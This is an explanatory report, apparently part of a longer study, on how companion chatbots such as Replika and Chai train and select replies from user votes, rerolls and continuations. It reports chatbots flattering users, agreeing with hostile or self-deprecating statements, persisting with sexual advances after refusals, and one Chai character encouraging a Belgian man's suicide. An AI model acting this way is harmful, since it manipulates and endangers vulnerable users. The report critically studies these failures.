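Wired's estimate of how much AI Dungeon play was sexual was possible only because of the security flaw. There is also no comparable figure for NovelAI, and if its encryption works as described, the company cannot calculate one from its stored stories.

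Outsiders could still run part of the missing experiment. NovelAI has released the weights of several retired models, including Krake, and the GPT-NeoX model that Krake started from is also public. A researcher could give both models the same harmless openings and compare how they continue. Outsiders cannot do this with AI Dungeon's version of GPT-3 because OpenAI never released the weights. The difference would show how training on NovelAI's chosen literature changed the model, without any training on its users' reactions.

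### Donated chats and opt-in training

The makers of Pygmalion, an open model for roleplay, asked people for their chats before using them. In *Training dataset?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sweetamino asked whether the training data was available. A project member replied that it came from various sources, "including community contributions", and that the team planned to release some of these contributions. Another user objected that holding back the rest would keep competitors from building a better model.

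*Training data*, an undated call for material that appears to come from the project's early days, asks for "anything that looks like you'd want the models to spew out". Its first suggestion is chats exported from Character.AI. The tool for exporting those chats is also in *11b's /wAIfu/ Toolbox*, a code collection by the developer 11b, along with a plan to build a dataset, fine-tune a model, play with it to find its faults, adjust the dataset and repeat. The project's reply on Hugging Face confirms that people donated material. Much of it likely came from Character.AI, but the evidence for that is this call and the export tool.

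Donation makes it harder to separate users' text from a model's. Character.AI's model wrote one side of each chat, so donors passed on its writing together with their own. PromptLayer's *pygmalion-6b* describes the training data as 56 megabytes of dialogue, part of it machine-generated. Any habits that Character.AI's model had picked up, including from its own users' reactions, could reach Pygmalion this way. People also choose which chats to donate, and they presumably choose ones they enjoyed, so a donated chat is partly an implicit rating.

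Sigurd and Pygmalion-6B, which Chai later used in an experiment, were both built on GPT-J. Comparing them would be fairer than comparing NovelAI with AI Dungeon, because NovelAI's staff fine-tuned GPT-J on novels and short stories while the Pygmalion project trained the same model on conversations. The amounts of training still differ, at about 300 million tokens for Sigurd and 48.5 million for Pygmalion, and prose and chat call for different kinds of reply.

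DreamGen, another story and roleplay service, does not train on private stories or roleplay by default, according to its *Terms of Service & Privacy Policy FAQ*. Users can opt in through an account setting, which allows DreamGen to use their content and related session context to train and evaluate models. Staff do not routinely read private stories but may do so in limited cases, such as when a user submits one for publication. DreamGen is therefore promising not to train on text it could read, whereas NovelAI's encryption is meant to prevent the company from reading stored stories.

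### What abstaining costs

A company that keeps no stories is slow to find rare faults. Suppose a model confuses two characters' names once in 2,000 replies. Twenty testers who each read 200 replies a day would see the mistake about twice a day between them, and might dismiss it as chance. A log of a million replies would contain about 500 cases, many of them followed by a reroll or an edit that restores the right name. A developer could collect these and train on the corrections. Without the log, the developer has to wait until enough users complain, and then ask them for examples.

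Users are also reluctant to report some faults. A writer whose story turned sexual without warning may not want to post the passage on Discord, and someone using the service to write sexual material about children certainly won't. Latitude's monitoring in 2021 was intrusive and often wrong, but it was meant to address a real problem. A company that cannot read stored stories has to prevent such text by choosing its training data carefully, or by running checks that keep no record while the model is writing.

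Not training on users' stories also limits NovelAI's choice of models. If it sent stories to OpenAI or Anthropic, its users would have to trust those companies' logging rules too, so it offers models it can run itself. AI Apps for Authors counts this as a drawback, because subscribers must wait for Anlatan to catch up whenever a competitor releases a better model.

NovelAI could recover some of the lost information by asking users to donate their stories. Its exported story files keep the retry history and mark which words came from the user and which from the model, so a donated file would contain nearly everything a company needs to train on rerolls and edits. Users with the most private stories would be the least likely to donate them, so the collection would underrepresent unwanted sexual and violent text.

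## Replika: choosing replies by upvotes and downvotes

Replika's users can vote each of its messages up or down. Luka, the company behind the app, has used these votes to choose which reply a user sees, to fine-tune its models and to compare models.

Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist, launched Replika in 2017 as a companion for lonely people. Users name their companion, design its avatar and choose a relationship, such as friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an early 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kuyda recalled that scripts and retrieval once made up about 90% of the product. In retrieval, a program picks a reply from perhaps 100,000 prewritten ones. By the time of the interview, language models made up about 90% of the product.

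### How past votes pick the next reply

Before Replika sends a message, a second model predicts which possible reply the user is most likely to upvote, according to *Replika in the Metaverse* (McStay, 2022). This reranker is a BERT model, a type of language model that interprets text instead of continuing it. Replika was therefore using best-of-N selection, with votes as the signal.

Suppose a user writes that her manager shouted at her. The reranker assigns a 0.84 probability of an upvote to a reply that offers a hug and 0.82 to one that asks what happened, so the app sends the hug. It will do the same whenever these two replies compete with these scores, so a slight preference in users' votes can make the chatbot strongly favor one kind of reply.

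McStay's description of the reranker is second-hand and leaves out how Luka trained the model and how often its predictions were right. McStay also wrongly says that Luka's own text generator, with 774 million parameters, was half the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The generator was half the size of the largest GPT-2.

### Replacing GPT-3 with a smaller model

Luka joined the test program for OpenAI's GPT-3 service in 2020 and soon decided to leave it. Denis Fedorenko of Replika explained why in a 2021 talk, *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How We Gave Up the OpenAI API"). Luka sent GPT-3 a sentence introducing a dialogue between two people, followed by the latest turns and the label of the next speaker, and GPT-3 wrote that speaker's line. Fedorenko said the replies were excellent, but Luka had to pay for them, could not experiment on the model directly and had to follow OpenAI's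 terms of use.

By then, Replika had more than 10 million registered users, who exchanged more than 10 million messages a day with it. A replacement had to handle 200 requests a second and write ten candidate replies for each, or 2,000 a second. It also had to match GPT-3's quality and be small enough for Luka to train on limited hardware.

Luka fine-tuned GPT-2 on Twitter conversations. Before release, it measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average −log *p* that a model gives to each token of a real reply. A lower perplexity means the model gave the real reply a higher probability. With live users, Luka measured the share of upvotes. Fedorenko's slides do not define this share, but the charts range from 65% to 85%, which makes sense only as a share of the messages people voted on.

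The team started with a 117-million-parameter version, then tried 345 million and 774 million, comparing each with OpenAI's service. Fedorenko said that quality does not always grow linearly with size. Luka had a record of the replies GPT-3 had written for Replika and of users' reactions to them, so it then fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter model on the replies that users had upvoted. It later did the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

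The charts have no printed values, and their lowest marks are 65% or 75%, which makes small differences look large. Fedorenko concludes that Luka's own model finished ahead of OpenAI's. Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence*, a user-made timeline, reports that positive ratings rose from 71% to 85% during 2021. It attributes the rise to GPT-3 but also reports that Luka had begun to leave GPT-3 by the end of 2020, so its figures are weak evidence of what caused the rise.

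The difference in training helps explain how a model with under 1% of GPT-3's parameters could win. Luka had trained it to produce the kind of reply that Replika's users upvote, and then scored it on upvotes, while OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on general text. The result shows that the small model did better on these users' votes, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on anything else.

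Serving ten candidates per message was expensive. Fedorenko says Luka reduced the cost by limiting both input and output to 100 tokens and adjusting the number of candidates to the load. When many people were online, the reranker could therefore have had fewer replies to choose from, so past votes would have had less influence on what users saw.

### Reranking compared with fine-tuning on upvoted replies

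Both methods use upvotes and downvotes, but in different ways. A reranker has to distinguish popular replies from unpopular ones, so it must be trained on both. If all ten candidates are poor, it can only choose the least bad one.

Fine-tuning on upvoted replies changes the text generator, making similar replies more probable. The training set excludes downvoted replies, so fine-tuning doesn't directly make them less probable. This matters because GPT-2 had its own faults. If it had learned an insult from Twitter that GPT-3 never used, users could not have downvoted it in GPT-3's replies, and fine-tuning would discourage it only indirectly, by making other replies more likely.

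Replika's users were also voting on text from another company's model, GPT-3. Luka's training text combined writing by Twitter users with GPT-3's output, and users' votes determined which of that output to keep. Past votes therefore affected each reply twice, first through the text used to fine-tune the model and then through the reranker, which picked one of the model's ten candidates.

### Short replies and too much agreement

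The podcast interviewer had noticed that Replika's replies were much shorter than ChatGPT's. Kuyda blamed overfitting, and "training on our own users' feedback a little bit too much", because users tended to like shorter, sweeter messages. This is mild reward overfitting, since each short reply may please the user while the conversation as a whole becomes thin. Votes were probably not the only cause, since Luka had also capped replies at 100 tokens and trained the model on Twitter, where people write briefly.

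Replika admitted a more serious fault in *Creating a safe Replika experience*, an undated post from after ChatGPT's release, which says that the voting system can cause the model to "prioritize likability over accuracy". When users upvote replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree and may endorse hostile or false statements. If a user writes in anger that a whole group of people is worthless, the model may agree. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 over a similar problem.

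In one example from the post, a user types "I'm not good enough" and the model agrees instead of comforting them. The company says this happens because the model takes the words literally and misses the wish for reassurance that a friend would hear, rather than because of votes.

The votes of people in this position should push the other way. People upvote replies that please them, and someone hoping for comfort would presumably downvote "Yes, you're right" and upvote "You are to me. What happened?" With enough such votes, the reranker could learn to prefer the second reply, even though it contradicts the user.

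But votes could still contribute to the mistake. People want a companion to agree with most of what they tell it, such as that their boss is unfair or that they deserve a day off. A small model trained on upvotes may learn to agree in general, even with the rarer statements where agreement hurts. It would need a better grasp of the conversation to recognize these exceptions, and the company did propose larger models as the remedy. That would help with the sad user more than with the angry one, because even a model that understood an angry user perfectly would still earn upvotes by agreeing.

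Luka also tried to counter agreement by fine-tuning the model on several hundred sample answers, written by its staff on subjects such as racism and abuse, so that it would stand up for itself more. In A/B tests, this worked reasonably well in short exchanges. For messages about self-harm, Replika went back to retrieving replies from a carefully chosen set instead of generating them. The app also asked people during a session whether the conversation made them feel happy, neutral or sad. Votes alone can miss this, since a user may upvote ten agreeable messages and feel worse at the end.

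### Sexual advances in app reviews

Many users complained that Replika made unwanted sexual advances. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language reviews from the American Google Play store, dated September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used a program to select the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human readers rejected 240 as mistakes, and the researchers analyzed the remaining 800.

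| What the reviewer described | Reviews (of 800) |
|---|---|
| Advances that continued after objections | 177 |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 |
| Romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 93 |
| Failed safeguards, such as downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings | 85 |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 |
| Harassment without enough detail to classify | 317 |

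A review could fall into more than one category. Some people had chosen the sibling or mentor setting to avoid flirtation, but the chatbot flirted with them anyway. One reviewer said the chatbot kept trying to start a relationship no matter how often they downvoted it. In 21 reviews, the writers said they were minors.

The study is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened. The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of those collected, but this is not an estimate of the share of users who had the experience, because most people never review an app. The researchers also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged, not the tens of thousands it did not flag. To save money, they had dropped the longest reviews, which may have contained the most detailed complaints.

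An earlier study of Replika's users, *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), found similar complaints, including suggestive pictures and roleplay that continued after users told it to stop. It also found that Replika had explained to some users how to take hard drugs and had threatened some with a knife.

### Votes, paid romance and users' own steering

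Votes are a plausible cause of the advances. Kuyda estimated that about 40% of users wanted a romantic partner, and those users would presumably upvote flirtation. Choosing among ten candidate replies could then make flirtation more common. If one candidate in twenty is flirtatious and the candidates are independent, the chance of at least one flirtatious reply in a set of ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reranker that always picked a flirtatious candidate when there was one would raise flirtation from 5% of messages to about 40%, and one that always picked a non-flirtatious candidate when it could would nearly eliminate it. Real candidates for the same message resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller.

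Pooled votes would also explain why downvoting seemed useless. The company's post describes using votes to fine-tune a shared language model. One person's downvotes would have no effect until the next round of training, when they would count alongside the upvotes of everyone who enjoyed the same kind of message. Users who found such messages repellent might have deleted the app by then and stopped voting.

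Kuyda said that users who wanted erotic roleplay could pull the whole product in their direction, and the podcast's host asked whether they did so through a data feedback mechanism that changed the chatbot's behavior for others. Kuyda replied that language learners, grandmothers and people looking for sex needed separate products, and neither confirmed nor denied that votes had changed the model. Luka had a classifier that tagged messages as romantic, so it could have checked by counting how people who wanted only a friend voted on those messages, but neither Kuyda nor the post gives such a figure.

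Paid features explain some of the complaints much better than training on upvotes does. Replika offered friendship for free but required a subscription for romance. Reviewers described blurred lingerie pictures followed by an offer to subscribe, in one case at the seventh message of a first conversation. A language model can learn from upvotes to write "I missed you", but someone at the company has to build the blurred image and the payment screen.

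The timing also fits. Kuyda wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 Replika ran on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on user feedback. Complaints surged more than a year later, around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. Erotic selfies from male avatars followed in December 2022, and complaints peaked that month at 2.97% of reviews. (The study's text says December 2023, but its data end two months earlier.) The selfie dates come from an update log that users compiled, and Namvarpour and colleagues do not rule out other changes in the same months.

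Kuyda denied that Luka had ever built sexual features or advertised the app as sexual. Users quoted in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* pointed to advertisements that promised sexual relationships. According to notes by Bruns (2023), *Consequences of the Romantic Chatbot Replika*, Tony Liao and Liz Rodwell told a 2023 conference that Replika was designed to steer people toward romantic and erotic conversation. The company had money at stake, since 60% of paying users said they had a romantic relationship with the chatbot, according to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader.

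Kuyda's explanation was that users had discovered what an unfiltered language model would write and steered it toward sex. Luka tried to stop this at first, around 2018, but relented after hearing from people with disabilities and people who had lost a partner. Users can steer the model easily because it continues whatever conversation it receives. This explains how a flirtatious chat becomes explicit, but not why Replika makes another advance to someone who has said no several times.

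Complaints also go back to 2017, when most replies came from scripts and retrieval, so fine-tuning a language model on votes cannot have started the problem. Few users would have upvoted the drug advice and knife threats, which look more like the result of training on unfiltered internet text. Paid features probably account for the photos and much of the surge in late 2022. Votes may have made the remaining flirtation more frequent and harder to stop, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

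### The removal of erotic roleplay and the Italian order

In February 2023 Luka restricted Replika to roughly what a PG-13 film would allow. DeepLearning.AI's *Hot Bot Turns Cold* reports that this ended sexually explicit chat for premium users, some of whom were heartbroken. Others told PC Gamer that even non-sexual conversations had become worse. Kuyda called the upset users a small minority and compared their reaction to an earlier outcry over Luka removing the option to choose the chatbot's profile picture.

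Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, analyzed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from a Reddit forum for Replika users. They found that users responded to sudden changes in the chatbot much as they might to betrayal or abandonment by a partner. About half of the posts they drew from were the forum's most popular of 2023, which would favor that year's angriest discussions.

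Accounts differ on why Luka acted. Italy's data protection authority had barred Luka from using the personal data of people in Italy, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Namvarpour and colleagues say the restrictions came in response to that order. Kuyda said "No one pressured us at all" and explained the change as a decision about safety and what kind of product Replika should be, one that cost the company some revenue. The order may have affected the timing of a change Luka was already considering.

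According to Henriksen and colleagues, the authority blocked Replika because it did not verify users' ages. Luka wrote in its post that users had to confirm they were over 18 and that the app reacted if someone mentioned being younger. But a child can type a false birthday, and the reviews by self-described minors suggest that some did. An order about personal data would also cover training, since messages and votes belong to identifiable accounts. The authority later fined the company, and Clank's *Replika Review 2026* (2026) gives the amount as €5 million.

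Harassment complaints fell sharply after the restrictions, but this does not show what had caused the advances, because a filter blocks a sexual message whether the model learned it from Twitter, from upvotes or from a user's own prompting. The fall may also be overstated. Namvarpour and colleagues measured complaints as a share of each month's reviews, so a wave of one-star reviews from people who missed the erotic roleplay would have lowered that share even if the number of harassment complaints had stayed the same.

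### Models and feedback buttons since 2023

In February 2022, Replika was still using a small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, according to LifeArchitect's archived *Replika* page. A year later, Kuyda announced that Replika would move to 6 billion and then 20 billion parameters for everyone, and 175 billion for subscribers. Replika's *Introducing Advanced AI mode* describes a model with "dozens of billions of parameters" that users could access by buying packs of messages.

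Luka also planned to collect more detailed feedback. Kuyda described letting users choose a goal for a conversation, such as feeling less lonely, and asking them afterward whether the conversation had achieved it and which messages had helped. Unlike an ordinary vote, this would link a judgment of the whole conversation to particular replies. The company's post also announced a regenerate button.

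Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 and stayed on as an adviser, according to MindSite News' *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). The new chief executive, Klochko, writes in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026) that the app's single goal is to help people flourish in real life. In 2026 the company released Replika 2.0 and claimed more than 42 million users. Replika's website calls the new version the first full rebuild in the app's history.

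Replika's feedback buttons have changed much less than its models. As of July 2026, a Replika help page lists an upvote and a downvote, plus love, funny, offensive and meaningless reactions that appear after a longer press. The page tells users that their feedback helps "your Replika" learn, though they may not notice a difference for a while. This sounds as if votes train each user's Replika individually, whereas the company's earlier post described them as improving a model that everyone shares.

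Replika's current models are called Stable, Beta and Ultra, according to a help page on languages. *How does Replika work* says that the app combines its own language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue. Votes can still help Luka choose among replies from an outside model or decide whether to replace that model. But Luka could change the model's weights only if the provider allowed fine-tuning. Luka left GPT-3 partly because it lacked direct access to the model.

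## Chai: reward models trained on continuations, rerolls and stars

Chai, a companion app launched in 2021, trained its models mostly on what users already did while chatting, such as answering a reply, rerolling it or leaving, whereas Replika's users had to press a button to rate a message. Chai's staff published their formulas and test results in more detail than Replika or AI Dungeon did.

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, previously ran an algorithmic trading company. In a January 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, he recalled that nobody wanted his first chatbots, which offered news and recipes. Then his sister built a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Chai later let users create characters by choosing a name, a picture and a prompt (written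 instructions for the model). Many characters can run on the same language model, so changing that model affects all of them.

### Measuring engagement

Irvine and colleagues use four measures:

- Mean conversation length = user messages in all sessions ÷ number of sessions
- Reroll rate = replies rerolled at least once ÷ all replies
- Star rate for *S* stars = ratings of *S* stars or more ÷ all ratings
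- Day-30 retention = new users who chat on the 30th day after their first conversation ÷ all new users in the group

The first of these is hard to measure because conversation lengths vary so much. On October 25, 2022, Chai recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Among long conversations, the number with *n* messages falls off roughly as *n*^−1.8. A distribution that falls this slowly has no finite average, so the average of any sample depends heavily on its few longest conversations.

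The team therefore averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the average more stable but excluded the longest conversations. If a better model lengthens a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation is no longer counted, and the average can fall.

### Turning conversations into labels

To train a reward model without paid annotators, the team wrote rules that automatically mark the replies in Chai's logs as good or bad.

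The continuation rule labels a reply good if the user sends at least *K* more messages. In a conversation with *N* replies, reply *i* gets the label 1 (good) if *i* ≤ *N* − *K*, and 0 (bad) otherwise, so the last *K* replies count as bad. (The paper's printed formula puts reply *N* − *K* + 1 in both groups, but the reply is bad under the paper's definition of *K*.) The reroll rule labels a reply bad if the user rerolled it and good if not. The combined rule labels a reply good only if both rules do.

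Suppose a conversation has six replies, *K* is 2 and the user rerolled reply 3.

| Rule | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | good | good | good | good | bad | bad |
| Reroll | good | good | bad | good | good | good |
| Combined | good | good | bad | good | bad | bad |

The continuation rule accepts reply 3 because the user kept talking, even though she rejected that reply. The reroll rule accepts reply 6, after which she left.

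People also leave for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Chai limited free users to 70 messages a day, and an unusually large number of logged conversations stop at exactly that length. The continuation rule marks the last replies in these conversations as bad even though Chai's limit ended them. Over millions of conversations, these errors mostly add noise, because almost any reply can come just before the limit. But goodbyes nearly always come last, so a reward model trained on this rule will learn to score them low.

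Chai Research reported on its blog that users rerolled about 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1% at a time when the app was sending more than 70 million replies a day. The daily totals were about 14 million rerolls, 2.1 million edits, 700,000 ratings and 6 million conversation endings. If the app was still asking for a rating on 5% of replies, users ignored about four requests in five. The company treats an edit as a sign that the user is very frustrated, typically after several rerolls, but users writing fiction may edit a reply for other reasons.

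### Choosing among candidate replies

The chatbot in most of the experiments was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because they had found that ordinary conversation data made its replies bland. The reward model was a much smaller GPT-2, adapted to output a single number, the probability that a reply is good given the conversation so far. The team used these scores for best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot generated four candidates for each reply and the system chose the one with the highest score.

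Even four candidates allow fairly strong selection. On average, the best of four random candidates scores higher than 80% of the replies the chatbot might have written, and the best of sixteen scores higher than 94%. For *N* candidates, the fraction is *N*/(*N* + 1). Whether users like the chosen reply depends on how well the reward model's scores match their tastes.

Chai tested each reward model on live users for about twelve hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions, and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model. For reward models trained on continuation labels, each tenfold increase in the number of labeled replies added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in mean conversation length. With the largest training set, 24 million labeled replies, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model.

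Increasing the data from 62,000 rows to 24 million, or about 390 times, accounts for about 30 points of that gain, at 11.4 points per tenfold increase. Another 14 points came from tuning, mainly from letting the reward model read the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges. Making the reward model larger helped less, adding about 5 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

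More candidates also lengthened conversations. Going from four to eight added 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen added 13.6%. But each doubling doubles the compute needed to generate replies, and extra candidates can slow the app down. When the team delayed replies by one second, mean conversation length fell by 3.0%, and a two-second delay cut it by 6.1%. A two-second delay would therefore cancel most of the benefit of going from four candidates to eight, and the team kept four.

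The selection method also worked on a chatbot that the team had not fine-tuned. Replacing Chai's version of GPT-J with Pygmalion's, which volunteers had trained partly on donated chats, lengthened conversations by 16.4% without a reward model. Adding the reward model to Chai's version lengthened them by 36.9%, and adding it to Pygmalion's brought the total increase to 54.3%. The combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains, so in this test training on different text and selecting replies by users' reactions contributed largely independently, with selection adding about twice as much.

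### Why star ratings helped so little

Chai's users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, three stars to 10.8%, two to 3.1% and one to 1.6%. The team trained three reward models on these ratings, each with a different threshold for a good reply.

A threshold of two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7 ± 2.5%, and a threshold of three by 9.8 ± 2.6%. The model trained to predict four stars gained only 1.24 ± 2.47%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding terrible replies matters more than finding top-rated ones. Alternatively, the difference between three and four stars may reflect the rater more than the reply, since some people rarely give full marks, in which case a reward model can't learn much about good writing from it.

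Both explanations concern conversation length, the only outcome the team reported for the star models. A reply rated four stars might make a user want to come back the next week without making the current conversation longer. The team did not run a retention test on these models, but its retention test of the other signals suggests that the result could have differed from the one for conversation length.

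### Longer conversations and returning users

In the short tests, continuation looked like a much better signal than rerolls. Trained on 12 million rows each, the continuation model lengthened conversations by 50.9% and the reroll model by 20.6%. This is unsurprising, because the continuation model was trained to predict whether people keep talking, and the tests measured how long they talked.

The team then assigned new users to four groups for thirty days. One group had no reward model, and the other three each had a GPT-2 reward model trained on a different target. All results are relative to the group without one.

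| Target of the reward model | Mean conversation length | Reroll rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
| User does not reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the actual retention rates. If, for example, 100 of 1,000 new users were still active on day 30 without a reward model, the continuation target would raise that number to about 112, the reroll target to 125 and both together to 130.

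Of the three training targets, the continuation target lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The reroll target barely lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much as the continuation target did.

One likely reason is that users may answer a question or a confusing reply without enjoying it. The continuation rule also misses most of the bad replies in a long conversation. If a user sends 60 messages and rerolls 12 of the replies, the continuation rule with *K* = 2 labels 58 of the 60 replies as good, including at least 10 of the 12 she rerolled. The reroll rule identifies all 12. XiaoIce's test of its emotion-recognition module had shown a similar split.

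Fewer rerolls cannot explain why the reroll-trained model brought more people back. The reroll rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and slightly more with the continuation target than with the reroll target.

Two features of the measurement may exaggerate the split between conversation length and return visits. First, the team averaged conversation length over the whole month, and a chatbot that keeps more casual users also keeps more of their short conversations, which lower the average. The reroll-trained model might therefore have lengthened individual users' conversations by more than the 3.6% rise in its average. Second, the average left out conversations of more than 100 messages, so it would miss any effect on the most devoted users. These are further reasons not to use mean conversation length as a measure of whether users want to return, but they also make it harder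 to say that longer conversations and return visits come from different kinds of reply.

The margins of error are also wide. If they are standard errors, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its uncertainty, and the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% is smaller than its uncertainty. The test is fair evidence that reroll labels are better for retention than continuation labels, but weak evidence that combining the two is better than using rerolls alone. It is also a single experiment on one app in one month.

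Chai would probably have missed the result under its usual procedure. It normally ran a thirty-day test on a reward model only if the model lengthened conversations more than the previous best, and training on reroll labels fell far short of that in the short tests. The team ran the longer test on the reroll-trained model anyway because they wanted to know whether rerolls could improve retention other than by lengthening conversations.

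All the evidence comes from the company that sells the app, and the paper has unfinished passages. It reports the benefit of raising *K* from 1 to 2 as "X%" and a margin of error as "X", prints one table twice, and contains a note to add a line explaining why GPT-2 did better than another model, RoBERTa. The main tables are complete. The team announced it was releasing the anonymized conversations with their labels, which would let outsiders check some of the work.

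None of the experiments measured sexual content, harm to users or the quality of the writing. A reward model that made replies more explicit, flattering or repetitive would have counted as an improvement if people stayed or came back.

### A death in Belgium

In late March 2023, the month the paper came out, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks talking to a Chai character named Eliza. According to De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023), he was a health researcher in his thirties who had young children, a history of psychological difficulties, and a growing fear of climate change. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), citing chat logs that La Libre reviewed, says he talked to Eliza more and more and came to believe it could help solve the climate crisis.

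Toward the end, he suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity, and the chatbot encouraged him. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), it also told him his wife and children were dead, and wrote as if it loved him and was jealous of his wife. His widow told La Libre she was convinced he would still be alive without these conversations. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, calls the case "a grave precedent" in Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

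A De Standaard reporter tested the app by creating a character and posing as a depressed person. The chatbot tried a few times to cheer the reporter up, then encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested contacting a helpline. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai and one of the paper's authors, replied that the bots "are meant to be friends" and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that appeared when a user mentioned suicide. Beauchamp told Vice that the team had worked around the clock on it. Vice found that the app still gave dangerous information about suicide when a user explicitly asked for it.

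The press reports do not show how much the chatbot contributed to the man's death, or whether a reward model selected the messages he received. GPT-J could have written such messages without a reward model. But Rialan told Vice that it would be wrong to blame GPT-J's makers, because Chai itself had optimized the model to be "more emotional, fun and engaging".

Chai's measures could not have distinguished this man from a satisfied user. Someone still chatting after six weeks counts as retained, and his messages count as continuations. In a crisis, a reply that persuades someone to close the app and call a friend will be among the last in the conversation, so the continuation rule will label it bad.

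### Blending several models

By early 2024 Chai had found a cheap way to make its chatbot more varied. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the app picked one of three models at random for each reply. The three were Pygmalion and a Chai model, each with 6 billion parameters, and Vicuna, with 13 billion.

Each model bases its replies on the whole conversation, including what the other two have written. If one model gives a character a dry sense of humor, the next is likely to keep it. The chance of any particular reply is the average of the chances the three models give it. Only one model runs at a time, so a blended reply takes no more computation on average than a reply from a single small model.

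Chai compared the blend with each of its parts and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, giving each system its own group of users for thirty days. Lu and colleagues measured retention and engagement, which they defined as the average share of a group's users active at a given moment. The blend beat GPT-3.5 on both measures while using about one-twentieth of the computation.

The comparison was uneven in the same way as Replika's with GPT-3. The small models had been further fine-tuned on conversations, and a reward model trained on data from Chai's users selected their replies. GPT-3.5 was available only through OpenAI's service, and the paper does not describe giving it either advantage. The paper also gives the group size as both 5,000 users and at least 10,000, and the day of the comparison as both day 20 and day 30.

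Lu and colleagues modeled retention on day *k* as *R*(1) · *k*^β, where *R*(1) is first-day retention and β is a negative number that determines how fast users leave. Vicuna alone lost users more slowly than the blend, but its first-day retention was much lower, and they estimated that its retention would take about a year to catch up. A company that picks models by day-30 retention could therefore reject one that would keep more users in the long run.

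The team had not trained the blend to use the three models in any particular way, so the gain came from choosing a combination and testing it on users. For a later version, they proposed training a classifier to pick the best model for each reply, treating rerolls as a sign of a bad choice. Beauchamp said in the 2025 interview that this kind of routing had proved expensive and not much better. Chai kept blending at random, for example by sending half of all requests to a smart model and half to a funny one.

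### Models from outside developers and three-hour tests

Chai also invited outsiders to submit models through a platform called Chaiverse. Beauchamp complained that middle-aged men in Silicon Valley were deciding what chatbots should find funny or boring, and he wanted users to train the models instead. But the people who submitted models were those who could fine-tune one, so most users took part only as judges.

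Chai runs each submitted model on its own servers and shows users pairs of replies from different models. After about 5,000 replies, it has enough votes to rate the model with Elo, a system borrowed from chess. In the standard version, a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of comparisons. According to Beauchamp, about 80% of submissions were poor.

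Developers might learn nothing about their model except its score, but Beauchamp said this was enough for them to improve. They would try one idea after another until something raised the score, then build on it. A developer can do this using only stories or chat logs as training text, but users' votes still shape the model because they determine which text the developer keeps using.

Voting appealed to Chai mainly because it was fast. It gave an answer in about three hours instead of thirty days, and the company went from testing a handful of models a month to at least 100 a week. Beauchamp did not say how well the votes predict who comes back after a month. In the 2023 test, conversation length ranked the reward models in nearly the opposite order from retention, though it too had seemed a convenient substitute.

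Models trained on votes can also score well through simple tricks. Beauchamp said he could make any model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and wondered whether such improvements were superficial. His solution was to rely on more human feedback and make it more robust. He also argued that people's tastes are similar enough for a single ranking to serve nearly everyone. Replika's founder had come to disagree and wanted separate products for different kinds of users.

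### Chai in 2025 and 2026

By January 2025 Chai was generating 16 candidates for every reply, four times as many as in the 2023 experiments. It could take the extra time partly because, unlike ChatGPT, it does not show replies word by word as the model writes them. It can compare candidates only once they are complete. Beauchamp described a simple reward model trained on about 50 million messages to predict whether the user would respond. This is the continuation target, which had the weakest effect on retention in 2023, but he presented it as a starting point and did not list every signal the company used.

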